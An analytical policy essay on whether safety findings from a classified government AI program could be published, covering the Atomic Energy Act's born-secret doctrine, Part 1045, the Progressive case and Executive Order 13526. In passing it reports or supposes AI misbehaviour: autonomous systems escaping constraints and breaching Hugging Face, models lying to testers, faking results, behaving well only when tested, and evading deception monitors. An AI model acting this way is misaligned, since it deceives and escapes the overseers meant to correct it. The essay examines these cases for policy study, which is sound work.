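# Publishing alignment research produced inside a classified government AI program

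## What a secret AI program would keep from outside researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Companies, universities and non-profit institutes do most of it today and publish much of what they find. If a government took over the development of the most capable AI systems and classified the work, only people with a clearance and a need to know would have access to the program's alignment research. Outside researchers, including those at companies building similar systems, would learn of a failure or a remedy only if some rule allowed its release.

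A state AI program is an effort run or controlled by a government to build the most capable AI systems. A safety finding is a result about how an AI system fails, how to detect the failure or how to prevent it. A capability secret is information that would help a rival build an equally capable system, such as a model's architecture, training methods or weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it). Governments have less reason to guard safety findings than capability secrets, since few people gain when a rival loses control of its AI. But the same document often contains both, because an account of how a model learned to cheat, for example, has to describe how it was trained.

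### What exists in late 2026

Private companies still build the frontier models. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on their own industry at the end of November 2026, and that Congress had by then passed no new law to impose any. The companies also keep secrets. Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new but impractical attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Axios reported that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

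The Genesis Mission is a federal AI program, but on the public evidence it appears to be neither wholly secret nor racing AI companies. President Trump assigned it to the Department of Energy in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order of 24 November that compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Mission is meant to train AI models for science on federal datasets and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Outside collaborators must comply with classification and export-control rules, so parts of it may well be secret. But the order also brings in companies and universities, and it requires the Energy Secretary to report the Mission's results each year, including publications. The first year's portfolio had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards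 to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry has committed $2.5 billion, partly as access to its own models.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Five days earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The name therefore gives little indication of the force's work. Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal role, and the charter also covers how the government receives reports of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express'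 *Who is Jay Clayton?* says that the force will not function as an AI research laboratory, though Trump had not stated its powers when The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) appeared. The Justice Department has a similarly named task force that coordinates law enforcement, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains.

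None of this proves that no secret program exists, since newspapers would not know about a well-kept one. A state takeover does have advocates, including Spencer Ackerman, who called for one in October 2026 (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Trump had said in June that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), but owning shares would not make any research classified.

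### Five kinds of safety finding

Alignment research yields roughly five kinds of product:

- Reports of a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems slipped out of their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an episode that Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) mentions. A failure report on such an episode records what the systems did, under what conditions, and how anyone noticed.
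- Tests. A tester might give a model a programming task that nobody can complete honestly, then check whether the model admits defeat or fakes the result.
- Training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the sort they prefer.
- Studies of a model's internals. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, on the activity inside a network, and use it to look for signs that the model is asserting something it represents as false.
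- Written arguments that a system is safe. Developers set out in a "safety case" why they believe a particular system will not cause serious harm in a particular use, and on what evidence.

Tests, probes, training methods, failure reports and safety cases differ in how outsiders could use them and how much they would reveal. Anyone with a model can run a published test, and the test need not reveal anything about the model it was written for. A probe is harder to check without the weights of the network it was built for. A training method is the most likely of the five to help a rival, because a model that does what people ask is more useful. Reporting that a system lied to its testers reveals nothing about how it was built, but reporting the conditions that made it lie might reveal a lot. A safety case detailed enough for an outsider to criticise would probably have to describe the system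 itself.

### The vocabulary of secrecy

The United States sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, by how much its disclosure could damage national security. Nuclear information has its own statutory category, Restricted Data. A clearance is an official finding that a person may see information up to a given level. Investigators check the applicant's criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and sometimes require a polygraph test. The process can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an essay on what a Manhattan Project for AI would involve.

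A security clearance alone gives access to little classified information. Its holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires the particular information. Programs with especially sensitive secrets divide this information further into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so a scientist in one laboratory may have no right to read the results from the next. In a state AI program, the person studying why a model misbehaves might not be on the list for information about how it was trained.

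Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, distinguish external secrecy, which keeps information from foreign rivals and the public, from internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues and even superiors. They argue that agencies need internal secrecy to maintain external secrecy. If each employee knows less, a spy inside the agency can learn less and a leaker can disclose less.

Whether most safety findings could be published would depend on the program's classification guide, which specifies which facts are classified, at what level and for how long. If the guide put all observations of model behaviour at Secret, a paper on a new failure would be classified from the start. Publishing it would then require declassification, the official decision that information no longer needs to be secret. Someone with a clearance who wants to publish must also submit the manuscript for prepublication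 review, in which officials check it for secrets. Alternatively, the program could keep the finding classified and share it with cleared outsiders, researchers who do not work for the program but may see its secrets.

### Too few people to catch the errors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He has in mind a company's project with the White House in on the secret, which is some way from a state program, but most of the argument carries over. It goes roughly like this:

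1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before the end of the decade.
2. The developers will hide it for months. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expects leaders to stretch that gap because they fear a public backlash, competitors and a forced shutdown. They will need few people, since the AI can do much of the research.
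3. They will tell the president. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might close it, whereas one who already knows will regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House will then bring in few outside experts, because each is a leak risk.
4. A few dozen people will therefore have the job of working out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials will read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss.
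5. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. In a system more capable than its developers, with wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic, and hurried development will probably produce at least a few.

He concludes that the likeliest result is superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. (He also worries that, if the AI does turn out aligned, the same small group will hold unprecedented power over everyone else.)

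The fifth step most needs evidence, and Kokotajlo supports it mainly with a comparison. SpaceX has the laws of physics and detailed simulations, and at the time of writing its Starship rocket still blew up on each launch; nobody has comparable laws for how training shapes a network's goals. This is a reason to expect surprises, but a weaker reason to expect surprises that stay hidden. In a footnote, he gives percentages for different kinds of misalignment, but they are hard to use because they cover types 0 to 6, while his list has five types plus "fully aligned", and they add up to 95.

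Kokotajlo first wants company heads to declare that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments or regulation would then require a company to publish the best results of its internal systems once its models passed some benchmark score. The company would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally, for alignment research and for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It would publish a safety case, keep it current and take public comment, and its employees could criticise the document in public without asking permission. The company would keep the weights secure. Kokotajlo thinks these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem, but does not show how he reached that figure.

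He used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and expects the Chinese government to learn what is going on anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

A state program would restrict criticism more tightly and make the remedies, publication and outside access, much harder to arrange. Employees could be prosecuted for disclosing classified work, and they could not post their doubts without prepublication review. The clearance process would also cap the number of reviewers. Giving ten thousand outsiders access would require a clearance for each of them, unless the government was willing to let people use a model whose construction it kept secret. Access is also a bigger request than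 publication, because it would let outsiders look for failures that the program's own staff never thought to test for, rather than only check the reasoning behind a published finding.

### Espionage and the theft of weights

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists over twelve months about how a US government-backed superintelligence project might work. The interviewees included intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and researchers at leading AI companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

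They base their case on the claim that superintelligence, AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, could give whoever controls it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. They judge that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. If so, an American lead in research is worth very little. National security professionals described to them how the US could lose that lead. In their scenario, a US company gets close to superintelligence, China observes this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work, Chinese agents sabotage the company's further progress, and Chinese firms finish developing the technology. The labs could not improve their security quickly once the danger was plain, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build.

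Some of the paper's evidence is public. It cites a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. Its most alarming claim, that nation states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, comes from unnamed lab insiders. The paper also redacts parts of its text, so readers have to take much of it on trust. It includes one dissent, from a former OpenAI researcher who thought it was too kind and guessed that OpenAI's leaders knew about the espionage and did not care.

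Weights deserve the worry because they are files that anyone with unrestricted access can copy, though they may run to terabytes. AI Frontiers describes a five-level security scale from researchers at RAND, a policy research institute. The top level is meant to defend against state services with upwards of 1,000 staff, who can hack a facility, recruit its employees, tamper with its hardware and read its electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND work, added that most work in the labs does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the harshest restrictions would fall on small groups. At its strongest, the argument from theft justifies extreme protection for the weights and probably for the training methods, but it gives much less reason to keep secret a test or a report that a model deceived its overseers.

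Kokotajlo's compromise of open access and closed weights has a security problem. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. In distillation, for instance, a rival trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Companies accept that risk with every model they sell, but a government might not accept it for its best model. Ten thousand outside accounts would also be hard to monitor.

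Harris and Harris worry about control as well as theft. They accuse private labs of cutting corners on control and raise the possibility that nobody can control superintelligence. They want a national project to assess its control techniques before deciding which capabilities to develop, though they would balance this against the need for speed. But their security measures would leave fewer people to do that work. They consider the large share of Chinese nationals among frontier researchers an espionage risk, and by one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. Screening these researchers out might well remove some spies, but it would also remove many competent reviewers.

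### How secrecy can help early research

Some also argue that secrecy is good for research itself. Joseph and Poznansky explain why secretive national security agencies have produced radical inventions, including the satellite, even though scholars broadly agree that openness inside an organisation helps it innovate. They use a principal–agent model, in which one person delegates work to another. Here a manager oversees a researcher who has a risky idea. Finding out whether the idea works requires a pilot study, which may cause political damage, for example by wasting public money or experimenting on people without their consent.

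In an open agency, the researcher cannot run the pilot without the manager knowing. The manager would then be responsible for it, so the manager refuses and the idea is never tested. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot quietly, at greater personal risk, and tell the manager only if the results look promising. If there is a scandal before then, the manager can plead ignorance, and people partly accept the excuse because they expect such agencies to keep secrets internally.

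Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot has a one-in-ten chance of revealing an idea worth 60 each to a researcher and their manager, so its expected value to each is 6, and that it causes 8 units of political damage. If the pilot is open, the manager bears 7 of those units and refuses, because 7 is more than 6. If it is secret, the researcher bears 5 and the manager 3, so both benefit. The researcher therefore has to hide the pilot from the manager even though they want the same thing. The manager would not monitor the researcher even if monitoring were free and perfect, because discovering the pilot would raise the manager's share to 7 and force them to stop it. Joseph and Poznansky derive both results from their model and describe them as surprising.

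They illustrate the theory with CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt at mind control, and argue that both might have been shelved without internal secrecy. The examples are fair because they show secrecy protecting a notorious abuse as well as a very useful satellite program.

Applying this to alignment is a reasonable extrapolation. Some alignment experiments look terrible to outsiders, such as training a model to deceive people in order to see whether the tests catch it. A secret program might allow an experiment like this that an official in an open agency might refuse to approve, but it might equally allow a reckless experiment with a dangerous capability. The mechanism also works by keeping the manager uninformed, so a program where only a few dozen people can spot a mistake loses one of them.

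Joseph and Poznansky place this benefit early, in the period of prototypes and first tests, and note that even secretive agencies may later share an idea widely across the national security community to refine it. Once the pilot is over and the manager has approved the work, the cover is no longer needed, and any remaining reason to keep the finding from outsiders is presumably the risk of espionage. But if everybody knew that each experiment would become public after, say, two years, the researcher and the manager would both expect the blame and might never start. Releasing the finding but not the names of the people who ran and approved the pilot would preserve more of the cover.

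## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment they exist, whether a weapons laboratory or a university student produces them, and they stay secret until the government releases them. Scholars describe this "born secret" doctrine as unique in US law. Other classified information becomes secret only when an official decides, under an executive order, that it should be. The Act does not cover AI research, but anyone drafting a law to keep AI research secret would probably start from it. The Act and its regulations also provide ways to release information, which a state AI program could copy too.

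### What counts as Restricted Data

The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) gives the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which has three branches. The term covers all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium);
3. the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

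Data that the government has declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category are no longer Restricted Data. The third branch of the definition extends beyond weapons to the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, so civilian reactor data are public only because the government released them.

The definition depends entirely on subject matter, regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work, or whether the author ever saw a government document. This breadth began in the Second World War. As Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, the Manhattan Project treated all atomic-energy information as "born classified", and officials gave little thought to the principles behind classification until they considered releasing some of it around the end of the war. A state AI program founded in a hurry could easily do the same and leave the rules for release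 until later.

### The 1946 and 1954 tests

The first Atomic Energy Act, of 1946, allowed the government to declassify data that "can be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The 1954 Act, still in force, changed the standard to data that "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security". *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*, a table on the Federation of American Scientists website, gives both wordings side by side.

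Read literally, the 1946 test forbids release if publication would do any harm. The 1954 test allows some risk, and an official can hardly judge whether a risk is undue without considering what publication would achieve. Suppose a report on a failing AI system would save a rival two weeks of work and help fifty outside teams fix the same fault. The rival's gain would be enough to keep the report secret under the 1946 wording, but under the 1954 wording an official could decide that the repairs justified it.

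The Act also requires the government to keep looking for information it can release. The official text, in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, directs the Atomic Energy Commission to determine "from time to time" which data it can publish without undue risk, and to keep Restricted Data and its classification guides under continuous review. (Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, and the Department of Energy now runs the system.) Once the department finds that data can be published without undue risk, it must declassify them, but the Act sets no deadline for that finding.

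In a policy statement in the same chapter, Congress said officials should permit and encourage the spread of scientific information to provide a "free interchange of ideas and criticism", which it considered essential to scientific progress. This reason for releasing information applies equally well to alignment research.

Publishing data that relate primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons requires the consent of both the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, and the president settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, is still classified. If the armed forces relied on a government program's AI systems, they would probably ask for a similar veto over findings about how those systems fail.

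### How declassification works under Part 1045

The working rules are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The department rewrote them in 2018 and amended them in 2023. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code, gives the text as of July 2026.

New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until the Director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. If no existing guide covers a document, staff must protect it as at least Secret while they wait, and the Director has 90 days to reply. The Director can classify the information only after finding that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. These limits make the "born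 secret" doctrine milder in practice than its name suggests.

Anyone can propose that the department declassify information. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, but it need not give a reason. The Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides, and the regulation sets no deadline. Outsiders can rarely describe a result they have never seen, so their proposals will tend to concern whole subjects, which the department may review if there is enough interest.

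People with access to the secrets have a stronger right to challenge a classification. Their agency must give an initial response within 60 days. If the response does not satisfy them, or none comes within 180 days, they can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification and then to the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. The regulation forbids retribution against them. In a state AI program, a researcher who thought a safety finding was wrongly classified could use a similar process without leaking anything.

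The two Directors use the same seven factors to decide what to classify and what to release:

- whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would discredit the system;
- whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger US weapons;
- whether it would significantly help an adversary to build nuclear weapons or make the materials for them;
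- whether it would help terrorists do so;
- whether it would damage US foreign relations;
- whether it would benefit public welfare, including public debate, education and economic growth;
- whether it would benefit a government program by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

The regulation does not weight the factors, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same report. The factors do not include the chance that outsiders would find a mistake, although an official could count that as a benefit to public welfare.

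Part 1045 also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to hold back anything "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety". Separately, information that relates solely to health and safety is presumed unclassified, regardless of motive.

Because of the word "solely", both rules protect information from secrecy only if it concerns nothing beyond health and the environment. Radiation readings from a town near a plutonium plant meet that test. An explanation of the leak might reveal how the plant makes plutonium, in which case neither rule would protect it. An AI program under the same wording could probably not withhold a bare warning that a model had deceived its testers. It could withhold the account of which training step had caused the deception,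 although outside researchers would need that account to avoid the same failure.

Some other presumptions make a similar distinction. The department presumes it can disclose that a weapon has a safety feature, such as an explosive that is hard to set off by accident, but that the weapon's vulnerabilities to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use are Restricted Data. An equivalent rule for AI would let a program announce that it monitored its models for deception while keeping secret how models had evaded the monitor.

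Authors can avoid some of these conflicts by putting Restricted Data in a classified addendum, which the regulation tells them to do when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. But officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. For example, a program could release ten unclassified reports on model failures and then find that an eleventh comparing them is classified.

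Restricted Data never becomes public automatically with age. The department must review its classification guides at least once every five years and declassify any topic in them that no longer meets the standard, but five years is a long time in AI research. A leak does not declassify the information. People with access must not confirm or expand on material in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data, because even a correction could reveal what is true. If outside AI researchers were relying on a test that staff in a secret program knew to be broken, this rule would stop the staff from telling them.

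The regulation may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May 2026, would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving objections, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, the statute would still keep Restricted Data secret and require continuous review, but the deadlines, the right to challenge and the health-and-safety rule would disappear. Any lasting provision for releasing AI safety findings should therefore be in the statute.

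### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to apply the doctrine to a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and gathered published material on the hydrogen bomb. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how the bomb worked. On 2 March officials told the magazine's editors that the article contained Restricted Data. Erwin Knoll, the editor, replied that he could not believe a writer with Morland's limited background had so easily discovered such an important secret. The magazine rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article, according to vLex's *The H-Bomb Case*.

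The government then asked a federal court to stop publication. It conceded that the science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and explained his reasons for granting a preliminary injunction in a 28 March opinion (Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*).

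This was a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, and American courts almost never grant one. Warren believed it would be the first of its kind in the country's history, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry. He thought a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, while a wrong decision against the government could contribute to nuclear annihilation. He found that the government had met its burden under the Atomic Energy Act and also the test of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm that two Supreme Court justices had used in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

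Because Warren relied on both grounds, his opinion is good support for restraining publication when the likely harm is catastrophic, but much weaker support when the information merely fits the Act's definition. That definition covers trivial nuclear facts as well as the workings of the hydrogen bomb.

The government's efforts to protect the secret showed how widely it had already spread. According to EBSCO, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs publicly available at Los Alamos, and the government then reclassified them and closed the library. The Department of Energy classified a letter about the case from physicists at Argonne National Laboratory to a senator. Warren's opinion on the magazine's request to lift the injunction was also classified, and the defendants never got to read it.

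In September, the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter set out much of the same information. An injunction against one magazine was now pointless, and the government abandoned the case the next day. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). Morland's article was the magazine's November cover story, according to The Progressive.

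The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether Congress can make information secret when a private citizen has worked it out from public sources, and the statute stayed in force. Warren's injunction was preliminary, issued before any full trial, and a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts. Nobody can be confident how the Supreme Court would decide a similar case today.

### Can an AI model contain Restricted Data?

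Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply the doctrine to AI models. They are Princeton researchers who write about AI and law, and their argument has four main steps:

1. Restricted Data is secret whoever produces it, so a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data.
2. It does not help that the model assembled the explanation from public sources, because Morland did the same and Warren still stopped him.
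3. If anyone can retrieve the information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be born secret. If a company keeps the weights and can filter what the model tells people, perhaps only the outputs are.
4. The Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Developers have warned in public that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, so a court might find that they had reason to believe it.

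They also argue that the Act may override state laws on the same subject. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons.

The first step is a sound reading of the definition, since "all data" has no exception for data that software produces. But the definition excludes anything the government has declassified, and much of the nuclear physics a model can reproduce has been public for decades. Part 1045 also requires a finding of undue risk before new information is classified. A confident but wrong bomb design would often not pose such a risk, and neither would a correct textbook-level account of fission.

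Part 1045 is a bigger problem for the claim that private information becomes secret automatically. It allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must then publish a notice that the decision exists. Under another provision, all new information within the definition is presumed secret until an official rules on it, so the regulation supports both readings. But Zhang and Henderson do not discuss the requirement for a written decision, and a company could reasonably argue that its model's output was not classified until that decision had been made.

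The regulation supports their case about weights more than they realise. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of weights that reliably produces a bomb design when run does seem to reveal it, even though nobody can read the design in the numbers. The same wording undermines their distinction between open and closed models. A filter stops a closed model from communicating the design but does not remove it from the weights, so a company whose engineers had no clearances would still be holding classified matter. The distinction matters much more for deciding whether the developer has illegally disclosed something than for deciding whether the weights are classified.

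It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a secret. A model might have memorised a design from a document, or it might be good enough at physics to derive one. A physics library contains what a talented reader needs to derive a design, yet nobody treats the whole library as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson raise this difficulty themselves for AI systems that do research on their own, and do not claim to have solved it.

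The paper's use of the Progressive case is its weakest part. The paper acknowledges that the ruling is not binding but does not mention that the government dropped the case. Judge Warren inferred the publisher's state of mind largely from how harmful the article was when he granted a preliminary injunction. Criminal prosecutors would have to prove state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and a general warning that future models may be dangerous is poor evidence that a developer knew about a particular output.

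Still, the Act gives the government a plausible way to threaten the release of a model that could design a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government set clear thresholds and offer a testing process that both small and large developers can use. They also wonder whether information controls are the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

### Why ordinary alignment research falls outside the Act

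Very little alignment research involves nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or reactors. A probe that detects deception, a test that catches a model faking its results and a method for training a model to follow instructions all fall outside these three categories. Doing the work in a Department of Energy laboratory would not change this, because the department's powers over Restricted Data depend on what the information is about. A government AI program would have to classify its alignment research under the executive order instead.

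A few kinds of alignment research may involve Restricted Data. To test whether a model will reveal how to build a nuclear bomb, testers may need questions and correct answers that are themselves Restricted Data. The Department of Energy would then control the release of the test and of any results that gave away the answers. It would also control the release of a safety case for an AI system that helps design warheads, if the safety case described the designs. A report on a model that lies about its progress on a programming task raises none of these problems.

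### What a born-secret law for AI would need

To make AI research secret from the start, Congress would have to create a new category of information, and its most important choice would be how to define it. A law that copied the Act's structure might cover "all data concerning the design, training or operation of advanced AI systems". That definition would include nearly every safety finding, including reports of how a model behaved, and the program would have to argue for removing each one from the category. A definition limited to weights, architecture and training methods would leave most tests and many failure reports open from the start.

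Congress would also have to decide what counts as advanced. Nuclear law could use special nuclear material as a physical boundary because few private people could obtain any, but AI research uses ordinary mathematics and computers that many companies and universities own. The law might set a threshold for computing power or measured capability, but researchers can study many alignment failures in small models, and the results may also apply to large ones. The law would also need to exempt what is already public, or it would restrict a large existing literature.

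The law's chances in court would probably depend on whether it covered private research. A born-secret rule for private AI research would restrain far more speech than the nuclear rule does, and the government would struggle to show that most of that speech threatened the immediate, irreparable harm that Warren found in Morland's article. A rule limited to work done by or for the government would be much easier to defend. It would also add less, since the executive order already lets officials classify such work. The main differences are that secrecy would be automatic and that a later president could not abolish it by order.

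If Congress did pass such a law, it should adopt the 1954 test of undue risk. Almost any useful safety finding might help a rival a little, and the 1946 test would keep it secret for that reason. The law would also need a better safety exception than the one in Part 1045. Replacing "solely" with "primarily" would help, but officials could still disagree about the primary subject of a paper that explained both a failure and the training that caused it. A firmer rule would require the program to publish the safety finding with the capability secrets removed, and to give an outside official a written reason whenever it claimed the two were inseparable. That decision would have to come within weeks or months, because a review every five years might well release a warning after everyone had stopped using the kind of system it concerned.

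An AI law could also allow findings to be released to some people before everyone else. The Atomic Energy Act already lets the president authorise sharing Restricted Data on health and safety with another country under an agreement, but the same provision forbids sharing weapon designs (text at govinfo). An AI law could let allied governments see how a model had failed and how to detect the failure, without giving them the means to build the model. Researchers at universities and companies would benefit only if the agreement let their governments pass the findings on.

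## Classification by executive order and the exits it allows

A state AI program could keep its alignment research secret without a new law. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, already lets officials classify government work on most subjects that bear on national security. The order still governed classification in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), at the National Archives, supervises classification. Its director's August post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026), describes the order as the source of the current rules. An ISOO notice of 17 August on appeals under the order (ISOO, 2026) cites the order's sections by their 2009 numbers and mentions no amendment, which suggests that the original text still stands.

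Classification rests almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear information as the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. A president who wanted a more secretive AI program could therefore quickly replace the current order, just as Obama revoked those of Clinton and George W. Bush, and remove most of its routes to publication.

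### What an official needs to classify a finding

Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions for classifying information and added a time limit:

1. The government owns or controls the information, or it comes from work by or for the government.
2. The person classifying it is the president, the vice president, a designated official such as an agency head, or someone with written authority from one of them.
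3. It concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official has reason to expect that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.
5. The official sets a date or event at which the secrecy ends.

Findings by the program's staff and contractors would easily meet the ownership condition. Research that a company did independently would not, unless the government bought or otherwise took control of it.

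The order's list of subjects would exclude very little. It includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security. The second category would cover a model's tendency to lie to its testers, which is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word.

The damage condition is a more serious test but still easy to meet. Any damage is enough for the lowest level, Confidential, and the official does not have to weigh it against the benefits of publication. In this, the order is closer to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 than to its 1954 successor. The official must be able to describe the damage but need not write the description down, and can mark the document with just one of the eight subjects as the reason.

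If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the information stays secret for ten years, or up to 25 if the official thinks it is sensitive enough. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, less than ten years ago. For AI, it might be better to end secrecy after an event than on a date, such as when the program retires the model or when an open-weight model shows the same fault. At 25 years, records of permanent historical value normally become public automatically, but agency heads can keep some of them secret for longer, including records that reveal current vulnerabilities of systems.

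### How a classification guide settles most cases

Only some officials can classify information for the first time, and they rarely do. Most classification is derivative, which means that an employee without that power applies an earlier decision to a new document, often by looking the subject up in a classification guide. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original one. This ratio is rough because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the agencies' data were notoriously poor and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has not published government-wide totals since.

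Whoever wrote the AI program's classification guide would therefore decide, before anyone did the research, whether most papers could be published. The order allows the official who supervises the information to approve the guide, and that official could well be the head of the program, who would have good reasons to protect the program's lead and few to worry about what outside researchers were missing.

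Under derivative classification, a document that draws on several classified sources also takes the latest declassification date among them. If a researcher combined a failure report classified for five years with a training method classified for 25, the new paper would be classified for 25 years. The order offers a partial remedy. Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified and, as under the nuclear regulations, should move a small amount of classified material to an addendum where they can.

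The guides often fail to meet the order's own requirements. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found that eight fell short on at least one requirement. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes guides that lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment, others that omitted the classification level of some items, and one that did not properly specify when secrecy would end. Nine guides are a small sample, but an AI program would probably write its first guide in a hurry, on a subject few classification officers understand.

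### Significant doubt and basic research

Suppose a researcher in the program writes a two-part paper. Part A shows that the program's best model behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise, and describes a probe that distinguishes the two cases. Part B traces the behavior to a particular training step.

Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. This should help Part A, because it is hard to explain how a rival would benefit from knowing that a model cheats on tests. But only the official's doubt counts, and the rule gives the researcher no right to go to court. If the classification guide already lists failures of frontier models as Secret, the employee who marks the paper has nothing to doubt. The rule would help much more while officials were writing the guide.

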